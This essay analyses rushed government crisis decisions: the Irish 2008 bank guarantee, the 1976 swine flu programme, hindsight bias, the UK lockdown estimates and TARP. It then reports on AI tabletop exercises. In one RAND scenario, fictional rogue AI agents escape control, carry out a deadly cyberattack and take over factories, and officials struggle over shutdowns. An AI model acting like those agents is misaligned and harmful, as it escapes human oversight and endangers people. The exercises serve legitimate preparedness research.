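Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the government does. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". But some facts only come out when a government acts. For example, it can't fully know how depositors will react to a guarantee until it announces one. Waiting is then worth less, and a small trial may be worth more. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that Arrow and Fisher's option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole, and that some of its conclusions change when the choice comes in degrees instead of all or nothing.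 Most crisis measures do come in degrees, so a government can often commit to part of a measure and keep its options open on the rest.

### Ireland's overnight guarantee

On Monday 29 September 2008, Anglo Irish Bank, a fast-growing property lender, was running out of cash. Its shares fell from €4.28 at Friday's close to €2.30 at Monday's. That evening Brian Cowen, the taoiseach (prime minister), met Brian Lenihan, the finance minister, along with the heads of the central bank and the financial regulator and a few officials. Nobody took official minutes, so *The Guarantee*, part of the Irish parliament's (Oireachtas) Banking Inquiry, had to rely largely on what people remembered.

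Kevin Cardiff, a senior finance official, wanted the state to take over Anglo, and the agency that managed the national debt agreed. Two of the agency's officials sat in an adjacent room while the decision was made, and nobody asked them in, though Cardiff passed on its view. The central bank had drafted an announcement of a six-month guarantee covering only deposits and loans between banks. The heads of the two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, came in at about half past nine and, according to Cardiff, asked for a very broad guarantee. During the evening, news arrived that Congress had rejected the first TARP bill, which made the next day's markets look even more dangerous.

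By morning the government had guaranteed the deposits and most of the bonds of six banks for two years. *Misjudging Risk* (2011), the report of the Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland, puts the total at €375 billion, well over twice Ireland's annual national income. The other ministers approved the guarantee by telephone between about 1.20 and 1.50 a.m. AIB's two representatives said they had gone home believing it would cover four banks, while Bank of Ireland's said they had understood it would cover six.

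Officials could have bought time. The Oireachtas Banking Inquiry found that the central bank had arranged enough support for every bank to open on Tuesday. AIB and Bank of Ireland had each agreed to lend Anglo €5 billion until the weekend if the state guaranteed repayment. But John Hurley, the central bank's governor, argued that emergency loans to Anglo would not stay secret and that the panic would spread to the other banks. He also told ministers they would have only one chance to restore confidence.

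Cowen believed he was choosing the more limited option. He saw nationalising Anglo as an open-ended guarantee, because the state would take on all its debts at once, whereas he could put a time limit on an explicit guarantee. But the time limit did not cap the amount the state would have to pay if the banks' losses turned out to be enormous within the two years. The Oireachtas Banking Inquiry's *Findings and Recommendations* records that the finance department had warned seven months earlier that an open-ended, legally binding guarantee should not be part of the government's toolkit. The department had also accepted that guaranteeing banks' solvency might be justified if the whole financial system was about to collapse, which is what Hurley feared.

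The government was committed in practice as soon as it announced the guarantee, although it legally had another month to change its mind because the minister did not formally bring the banks into the scheme until 29 October. Depositors moved large sums into the banks at once and would have taken the money out again if the government had backed down. Cardiff told the inquiry that officials were soon "beyond the no return point". Ulster Bank, which the guarantee did not cover, lost billions in deposits within weeks.

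In 2010, Patrick Honohan, who had become governor of the central bank a year after the guarantee, considered recommending that the government cancel it for Anglo and Irish Nationwide, a smaller property lender. He decided against it because the state would have been defaulting on a promise written into law, and the European Central Bank might have made it pay anyway.

### What the guarantee cost and what a pause could have saved

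Honohan (2015), in *Major banking decisions in Ireland during the financial crisis*, estimated that the state spent about €64 billion gross on the banks, at a net cost of about €40 billion. The state auditor later estimated the net cost at €45.7 billion at the end of 2021, according to RTÉ's *Measures to stabilise banks to hit €45.7 billion*. Anglo and Irish Nationwide, which the state had merged, accounted for €37.3 billion of net losses.

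Most of that money was lost before the meeting began, because the banks had made the bad loans years earlier. Honohan thinks the best alternative that night would have saved the country between €2 billion and €10 billion. The higher figure assumes that other European governments would have agreed to share the losses, which nobody can know. Even €2 billion is a large loss, but it is far less than people usually blame on the guarantee.

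A few days' pause would probably not have revealed how bad the loans were. The regulator told ministers all six banks were solvent, and the first detailed valuations of the property loans did not arrive until March 2010. But officials could have learned something by asking the bankers in the building. AIB's chairman later said his bank had thought Irish Nationwide was "irretrievably broke". The bankers also persuaded officials to drop a line from the announcement that said all the banks were solvent, and that request might have led officials to ask why.

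The Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland thinks officials could have used the days until the weekend to examine the weakest banks and talk to other European governments. On 12 October, less than two weeks later, euro-area leaders agreed to coordinate their bank rescues. But the Commission warns that a pause carried very serious risks, because lenders might have lost confidence.

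The best use of a pause would have been to narrow the guarantee. Holders of bonds with years left to run could not withdraw their money on Tuesday morning. As Honohan told YPFS (2022), a Yale research programme on financial crises, "That's not going anywhere." He would also have left out subordinated debt, whose holders agree to take losses before ordinary lenders. The government's defence to the Oireachtas (2010) was that the banks needed continued access to bond markets, and that a default on subordinated debt could have triggered the whole guarantee. That risk was a reason to deal with the debt within the next two years, but it did not justify guaranteeing it overnight.

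### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January and February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a swine flu virus. Harvey Fineberg, who later studied the episode, told WNYC Studios that one soldier got up from his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Scientists linked the virus to the 1918 pandemic. In March David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, sent his superiors a memorandum that gave them two weeks to decide whether to vaccinate the whole country. President Ford announced the programme that month.

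*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that more than 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. Officials suspended the programme in December after linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal.

In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer had joined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start buying eggs and growing the virus quickly to have any vaccine by autumn, but the government did not have to decide in March whether to inject it into 200 million people. It could have had the vaccine made and stored until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised on vaccines, had suggested something like this, but so mildly that other members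 barely remembered it.

Alexander had also asked what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. Nobody answered him. By summer no further outbreak had appeared, and Ford needed an answer. The only uncertainty he had mentioned in March was whether a pandemic would come. His advisers still told him that one was possible and that its probability was unknown, so he had no grounds for changing his mind. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to estimate the probability. If they had estimated 10 per cent in March, they would have had to say in July whether they still believed it.

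One scientist described the committee's reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table with four boxes, one for each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and vaccination programme or no programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as harmful. This is like setting the harm from an unnecessary strike to zero in the example above. If vaccinating people needlessly does no harm, waiting can never have any value.

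The main objection to storing the vaccine is that it protects nobody until they receive it. Sceptical state officials claimed afterwards that they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, but by then they knew they would never have to prove it. If infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, 100 cases would become about 410,000 in 60 days. So the trigger for vaccination would have had to be very sensitive, and the states would have needed their plans ready. Both were possible by the autumn of 1976, after months without a second outbreak.

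### Expiry dates, stages and review triggers

A measure with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts, which is why Congress had to keep renewing parts of the PATRIOT Act but not the 2001 authorisation for war. Expiry dates work less well for financial promises, because lenders plan around them. In September 2010, as Ireland's bank guarantee ran out, the banks had to repay a large amount of debt at once and depended increasingly on emergency loans from the central bank. By November, Ireland was negotiating a rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Weak public finances also contributed, and a narrower guarantee for new borrowing, introduced in late 2009, had not prevented the problem. Ending the original guarantee in stages would probably have been safer than ending it all at once.

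Acting in stages lets a government commit to one part of a measure and decide on the rest later. It preserves the most freedom when the next stage needs a new decision. The second half of TARP's money did not need one, so it would go ahead unless someone acted to stop it. Stages are also risky when the aim is to restore confidence. Cowen feared that if investors judged a first measure too small, they would not believe the next one. Roosevelt's bank holiday avoided this problem by stopping withdrawals while officials decided what to do, whereas the emergency loans in Dublin would have let depositors keep withdrawing their money.

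A review trigger ties a new decision to an event instead of a date. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, recommended in 1977 that health officials set points at which to reassess programmes based on very limited evidence. Sencer replied that they had already done this three times in 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that there were reviews of a sort, but think reviewers need a list of the assumptions behind the original decision. In 1976 the list would have included the assumptions that one dose per person would be enough, that publicity would be favourable and that no new law on liability would be needed. When manufacturers could not get insurance, officials would have known that the assumption about liability no longer held.

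### Temporary measures that stay

The economist Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand in a crisis and never shrink all the way back. Officials and the people who benefit defend the new powers, and the public gets used to them. American employers still withhold income tax from wages under a system Congress introduced in 1943, during the Second World War. Congress temporarily raised the limit on deposit insurance when it created TARP, then made the increase permanent in 2010.

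Higgs is right that calling a measure "temporary" is little proof that it will end. But measures that last are easier to notice than ones that end. England's first lockdown rules are gone, and the US Treasury's power to buy assets under TARP ended in 2010. Some measures also last because people decide they are useful, not because people can't get rid of them.

A government can include this risk when it compares its options. Suppose the pause in the example has a one-in-four chance of becoming a permanent burden that costs 200. Its average cost then rises from 18 to 68, which makes it no better than striking at once.

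### When keeping options open becomes indecision

A leader who doesn't want to choose can always say that more information is on the way. A government can test whether waiting is worthwhile by asking what it expects to learn, by when, and what it would do with each possible answer. If every answer leads to the same action, there is no reason to wait for the answer. The officials in Dublin had some reason to doubt that they would know more by Friday, but they never listed what they could find out.

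Sometimes a promise works because the government can't take it back. The Irish guarantee brought money into the banks at first partly because depositors believed the state was bound by it. They would have had much less trust in a guarantee that ministers could cancel. That is a good argument for a firm promise to people who could withdraw their money the next morning, but it doesn't apply to bondholders who had no way to withdraw theirs.

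## How to judge a rushed decision afterwards

People reviewing a crisis decision know how it turned out, unlike the officials who made it. That knowledge makes the result look more predictable than it was (hindsight bias) and the decision look wiser or more foolish than it was (outcome bias). A fair reviewer has to disregard the outcome and ask what officials knew and how they reasoned. Most reviews also need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if officials had decided differently, and even careful people get these estimates wrong.

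### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. False endings also raised the estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent among those told no result. Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons, using this war and three other events. Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

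The ending also changed which facts seemed important. All the students read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. In the same way, an old memorandum can easily stand out to an inquiry because what it warned of later happened.

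Hindsight bias may be weaker than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a fairly large effect among 890 people. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. The other failure, from 2024, has a similar title to Seda's and reports its result in almost the same words, so it may well use the same data.

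*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might help. An inquiry could try this by reading the documents from the time in date order and writing down, at each point, what a sensible official would have expected next.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias can persist even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision at 0.85 when the man lived and at −0.05 when he died. They knew the 8 per cent figure both times, so they could learn nothing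 from the death about the quality of the doctor's thinking.

The original result came from only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the few dozen participants who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success.

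In the same experiment, people judged doctors and patients about equally when the operation worked, but when it failed, they judged a doctor who had made the choice more harshly than a patient who had chosen for himself. Officials nearly always decide for other people, so people may judge them more harshly too, although the experiment didn't test judgments of governments.

### Judging how officials decided

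Reviewers can judge a rushed decision by what officials knew, which options they considered, and whether their reasoning fitted the evidence. What officials knew should include what they could have found out in time, because otherwise they could be excused for failing to look. In March 2020 the British government did not know how many people had the virus. But Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that laboratories could process 1,500 tests a day by 11 March and over 6,000 by 20 March. A fraction of those tests would have been enough for a useful survey of randomly chosen people, yet the first survey samples date from 25 April. Hospitals needed tests too, but ministers could still have known much more about how many people were infected.

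This way of judging depends on records, which are often poor. Nobody took official minutes on the night of the Irish bank guarantee, and SAGE's minutes left out dissent. Officials who expect an inquiry can also stage a good process by holding a meeting to discuss options they have already rejected, or by asking for a memorandum that supports a choice they have already made. Kennedy knew his recorder was running when he spoke to the ExComm.

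Outcomes are some evidence of how carefully a decision was made. Baron and Hershey accept that a reviewer may reasonably use them when the decision maker knew things the reviewer does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. Suppose careless decisions end badly 60 per cent of the time and careful ones 30 per cent. A reviewer who has no records and starts with even odds should put the chance of carelessness at two-thirds after a bad outcome. If the reviewer has good records, the outcome should change the estimate much less. Herek and colleagues' study of 19 crises is useful partly because luck matters less across many cases than in any single one.

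### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The best-known counterfactual about Britain's first lockdown is that starting it a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) produced this estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They modelled how the virus spread through the population and care homes in seven regions, and how patients moved through hospital. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital records, test results and antibody surveys, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

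| Timing | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 48,600 | Not used here |
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The first two rows differ by 23,000 deaths. If 48,600 is taken as fixed, the interval in the second row implies about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. The count stops on 1 July, so it excludes later deaths. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward, so some of the 23,000 people might have died later in the pandemic.

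Summaries and news coverage stated the modelling result with more certainty than the original paper did. Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths, and the main text of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report used the same words. But the report's executive summary said that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" by 48 per cent. The Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* said that modelling "shows" the effect. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the Inquiry had found that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths".

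The Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates official statistics in Britain, wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026. It did not question the conclusion that the lockdown came too late, but it found that "established" overstated how certain the 23,000 figure was. It had also checked with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, what the figure represented. It was the combined effect of starting both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, which the published paper had not made clear.

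The estimate depends heavily on whether a model moves only the lockdown a week earlier or the voluntary measures too. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler model and stated openly that it moved both. Its estimate was higher, at 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. In its data, confirmed cases grew by about 21 per cent a day before any measures took effect and by 6 per cent a day under the voluntary ones, then fell by 4 per cent a day under lockdown. Moving everything a week earlier removes a week of the fastest growth, which cuts cases by 74 per cent (1/1.21⁷ is 0.26). A rough calculation with the same rates gives a cut of about 40 per cent if only the lockdown moves, because that removes a week of the slower growth. On these models, an earlier lockdown alone would still have saved many lives, but probably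 far fewer than 23,000.

Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive and promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. He also argued that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model, which is a fair defence of the finding. But he said that Ferguson's clarification "does not change the position", because the report had already explained that such modelling is uncertain. This answer is weaker, because readers can't learn from a warning about uncertainty that the number measures something else.

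### Whether infections were already falling

Wood and colleagues question whether infections were still rising just before the lockdown. They worked backwards from the dates of hospital deaths, using the typical time from infection to death (a median of about 23 days). They estimated that new fatal infections in England peaked before the lockdown began. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started put the peak slightly earlier.

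A fall in cases and deaths after a lockdown does not show that the lockdown caused it, though many people believe it does. Governments impose lockdowns only when cases and deaths are rising, and every wave eventually falls, so a fall will follow even if the lockdown has no effect. Cases and deaths also lag behind infections by a week or more, so they can still be rising after earlier measures have worked.

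Wood and Ernst Wit object that the Knock model allowed contact rates to change direction only at chosen dates of government action. When they rebuilt the model with a more flexible curve, infections peaked before the lockdown. They also changed several other rates and used a simpler fitting method, so the curve may not account for the whole difference. A method that fits a smooth curve to the deaths might also blur a sudden drop on 23 March, but Wood tested for this and found that it did not explain the early peak.

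In *The Spectator*, Wood wrote that his results made the claim of about 20,000 avoidable deaths "rather questionable". They weaken the Inquiry's description of that number more than the number itself, because the model behind it moved the voluntary measures a week earlier too. But by shifting the whole pattern of contacts by seven days, the model also assumes that people who had begun to stay at home out of fear would have done so a week earlier. They might not have, because the news was less alarming then.

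Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns pushed infections down further and made waves subside faster, but think official models neglected the harm lockdowns did. They put the cost of Britain's measures at £1 trillion and the gain at 3 million years of life at most. That is more than £300,000 per year of life saved, over ten times the usual limit for a new medicine. This is a reason to doubt the whole policy, but it doesn't support starting later, because in Arnold and colleagues' model, acting a week earlier would have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

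### What TARP cost and what it achieved

TARP looks much less expensive now than it did at first. In March 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost $356 billion, partly because it assumed the Treasury would use all $700 billion. The Treasury eventually paid out about $443 billion, and the official estimate of the final cost is about $31 billion. Most of the losses came from help for homeowners, carmakers and AIG, while the government made a profit on its investments in banks.

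Despite that profit, the investments may have been costly when the Treasury made them. Suppose the Treasury lends $100 million at 5 per cent to a bank with a one-in-five chance of failing and repaying nothing. The expected repayment is 0.8 × $105 million, or $84 million, so the loan costs taxpayers $16 million on average. If the bank survives, the accounts show a gain of $5 million, but praising the loan for that gain would be outcome bias. The economist Deborah Lucas, who included a charge for risk, put TARP's cost at about $90 billion.

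The official figure also leaves out support from outside TARP, such as Federal Reserve loans and government guarantees of bank debt, which helped the banks repay. It excludes the tax breaks the Senate added to win votes, and any later losses from banks taking more risk because they expect another rescue.

The benefits are harder to measure because so much happened at once. In mid-October 2008, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, and the FDIC guaranteed their new debt. European governments were rescuing their own banks, and the Federal Reserve was preparing to lend directly to companies. The Treasury also invested in nine large banks together, so no similar group of banks went without the money and could serve as a comparison.

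The economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales used market prices to estimate that the October package raised the value of the largest banks by $130 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $21 billion to $44 billion. This is good evidence that investors thought the package made bankruptcy less likely. But the estimate covers the debt guarantee as well as TARP, and it doesn't measure how many jobs either one saved.

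The officials' decision process had both strengths and weaknesses. They had compared several options in April and were willing to drop a poor plan within days of the law passing. However, a Treasury spokeswoman admitted that the $700 billion figure was not based on any particular data.

### What a peaceful end proves about October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis ended without war, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous it was. According to Sorensen, Kennedy thought the chance of war had been between one in three and even. Bundy later put the risk of nuclear war at no more than about one in 100. War and nuclear war are different events, but suppose a historian treats these as rival estimates of the same risk, one-third and one-hundredth, and begins by thinking them equally likely. Peace had a 67 per cent chance on Kennedy's estimate and a 99 per cent chance on Bundy's. After learning that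 there was no war, the historian should raise the probability of Bundy's estimate from 50 per cent to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.67), or about 60 per cent.

Fischhoff made a similar point about the chance that nuclear war would break out in the 1960s. Because no such war happened, an estimate of 100 per cent must be wrong, but nobody can disprove an estimate of zero, 7 or 98.6 per cent.

Evidence about what happened during the crisis, such as the unauthorised U-2 shootdown and the short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba, is more informative than how it ended. But the ExComm did not know about those warheads, so it doesn't deserve credit for avoiding the danger they posed. Kennedy deserves some credit because he worried about where an attack might lead and chose a step that allowed for unpleasant surprises. He would deserve the same credit if the blockade had ended in war through an accident nobody could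 have foreseen.

### Questions for a fair review

- What did officials know when they decided, and what else could they have found out in the time they had?
- Which options did they compare, and did they dismiss any without examining them?
- Did their reasons fit the evidence, and do records from the time support the reasons they gave later?
- If another choice would have been better, exactly which actions does the counterfactual change, and on which dates?
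- How wide is the range of estimates, and does the result survive when somebody changes the main assumptions?
- Does the comparison include the costs of both choices, including those that came later or fell on other people?
- Would the reviewers have reached the same verdict on the same records if the crisis had ended the other way?

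## What simulated AI crises show

No government has faced an AI emergency on the scale of the 2008 bank failures or the pandemic, so there are no past decisions to review. The closest substitute is the tabletop exercise, a role-played crisis in which participants make decisions as officials would. Since 2025, research organisations have run many of these exercises about AI, some with serving officials. Participants often got stuck on basic questions, such as who had caused the crisis and whether it was a crisis at all.

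### Two turns in two hours

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a large series called "Day After" exercises. Ten to 16 participants typically play the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options from their imaginary staff and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. At the end they review their first choices.

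A session takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, who works on the series, says RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. He counts more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

### Who was to blame

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the scenario, which RAND ran four times in 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over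 factories.

In the first turn, participants' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter action against Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

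The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Unlike Kennedy's advisers in 1962, who knew the missiles in Cuba were Soviet, participants were unsure who was behind the crisis. They wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly, but they also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

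All four groups wanted to shut down dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk and would have needed help from the companies that made and ran them. In the second turn they wanted to attack the AI agents, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks that officials would need to coordinate any of this.

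### Whether it was a crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The sessions drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

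In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared that was just as capable but had few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government could no longer limit the attacks by pressuring one company.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. The 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency had largely settled that question for the American groups. A growing wave of cyberattacks is more like the early weeks of an epidemic, when no single event marks the start of the emergency.

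Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. A useful threshold has to allow for how much the attacks will grow before the government can act. Suppose a country can cope with 800 organisations under attack, the number doubles daily, and the government needs three days to respond. The government would have to declare a crisis at 100, when the problem still looks manageable.

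### Relying on the developer's account

The European officials had no independent way to test FlowGPT, so they relied on whatever its developer chose to tell them. Bank supervisors had a similar problem in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank told them on the morning of its run that deposits were stable. The European officials also had a political reason to hesitate, because the state had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer and acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

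*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the same problem after six runs of a RAND exercise. In the scenario, China decides to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. By one common definition, AGI could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Then a leading American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Participants had to judge whether such claims were true, although a company asking for help has a reason to exaggerate.

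They also disagreed about the decision window, partly because they had different ideas of what AGI was. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted aggressive action that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Others worried more about safety and would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

### Other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. That would also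 help in a natural pandemic, so a government could justify paying for it without first deciding whether to restrict AI models.

Less is public about RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario. Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, hosted a "cyber surprise" exercise with RAND in May 2026 (Sunnylands, 2026). The guests included senior officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of AI laboratories. The discussions were off the record, but the guests shared a concern about whether existing systems could keep up with AI.

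In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation in Washington that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's report, quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for the scenario. He also thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered every threat.

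The scenarios in RAND's exercises are written in advance. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, instead had an AI agent play China against a bipartisan group from two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the game, in which both sides divided limited resources among ten targets during a crisis over Taiwan. The Americans spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. As the Americans adjusted, it moved on to the logistics software they had left undefended. This was a single game about a conflict between states, not an AI emergency, but it tested how an opponent exploits each choice the defenders make, which a scripted scenario can't do.

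### What the exercises cannot show

The RAND sessions last two hours, and participants don't lose a night's sleep or have to answer for deaths if their advice is bad. The sessions also end with a recommendation, so they don't show whether anyone would carry it out. The shoot-down order of 11 September failed at that stage.

The designers also shape what participants worry about. In Robot Insurgency they hid the attacker's identity and then asked participants who was responsible, so naturally blame dominated the discussion. The finding that different suspects led to incompatible responses is more informative, although the designers had also written some of the options. They emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible on the evidence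 from current systems, but warns that more capable ones might behave differently. Girven says the exercises are meant to prepare people, not to predict events, which is fair as long as nobody reads a scenario as a forecast.

The samples are small, too. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, and only 17 were current or former government officials. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. Even a reaction that all four groups shared may not be typical. If only 47 per cent of groups would react that way, all four would still do so about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). RAND also looked for participants whose work involved AI or national security, rather than picking them at random.

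The exercises show more clearly what people want than whether having it would help. Smith and colleagues suggest that future groups might be able to identify the attacker quickly. RAND could test whether better information changes groups' decisions by giving that ability to only some of them, chosen at random.

### Proposals for preparing

Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all beforehand, so they want contingency plans. Participants asked for several, including plans for public messages, targeted shutdowns and contacts with other governments. They also asked for a back channel to China. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) similarly argue that governments should settle how they will make decisions about AI-enabled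 cyberattacks before they know exactly what attackers will be able to do.

Huang's doubt about writing a complete manual is reasonable, but an incomplete plan can still be useful. In past crises, officials mostly took finished pieces from plans, such as a draft law. An up-to-date list of which companies can switch off which systems would be one such piece and would help in several scenarios.

Shutdowns are hard to plan. Some participants in every Robot Insurgency run thought that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI, in which case switching off every advanced system would also disarm the defenders. Nor can anyone recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports bipartisan support in Congress for requiring a "kill switch" on advanced AI, but also experts' doubts about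 whether anyone could turn off all AI systems.

Some people in AI policy also want advocacy organisations like theirs to keep a "February 2020" checklist, named after the weeks before Covid-19 dominated politics. Each organisation would list specific tasks for the one to three AI crises it considers most likely and update the list twice a year. It would also use the list to work out which policy drafts and contacts it still lacks. Supporters argue that policymakers have no time to think in a crisis and use what is ready, which fits the history of the PATRIOT Act. They accept that most guesses about the crisis will be wrong, and that an organisation that raises a false alarm will lose credibility.

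The larger risk is that a prepared agenda may not suit the crisis that happens. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately rehearsing the political aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They plan mainly to educate members of Congress, and hope to shape the laws that leaders turn to afterwards. OpenAI told Curi that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If officials have no drafts of their own, they may have to choose between those of companies and campaigners in the first days of a crisis.

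### What governments have in place

The United States already has a general plan for cyber emergencies, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that a December 2024 draft update includes a scale from zero to five. Level five, or "black", means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. The attack in Robot Insurgency would almost certainly be level five. But the scale rates an incident by its consequences, so it may be less useful for deciding when many smaller attacks add up to a crisis.

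Most of the newer American measures concern testing and cooperation with companies:

- **June 2026:** President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary.
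- **August:** The White House finalised the testing framework but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.
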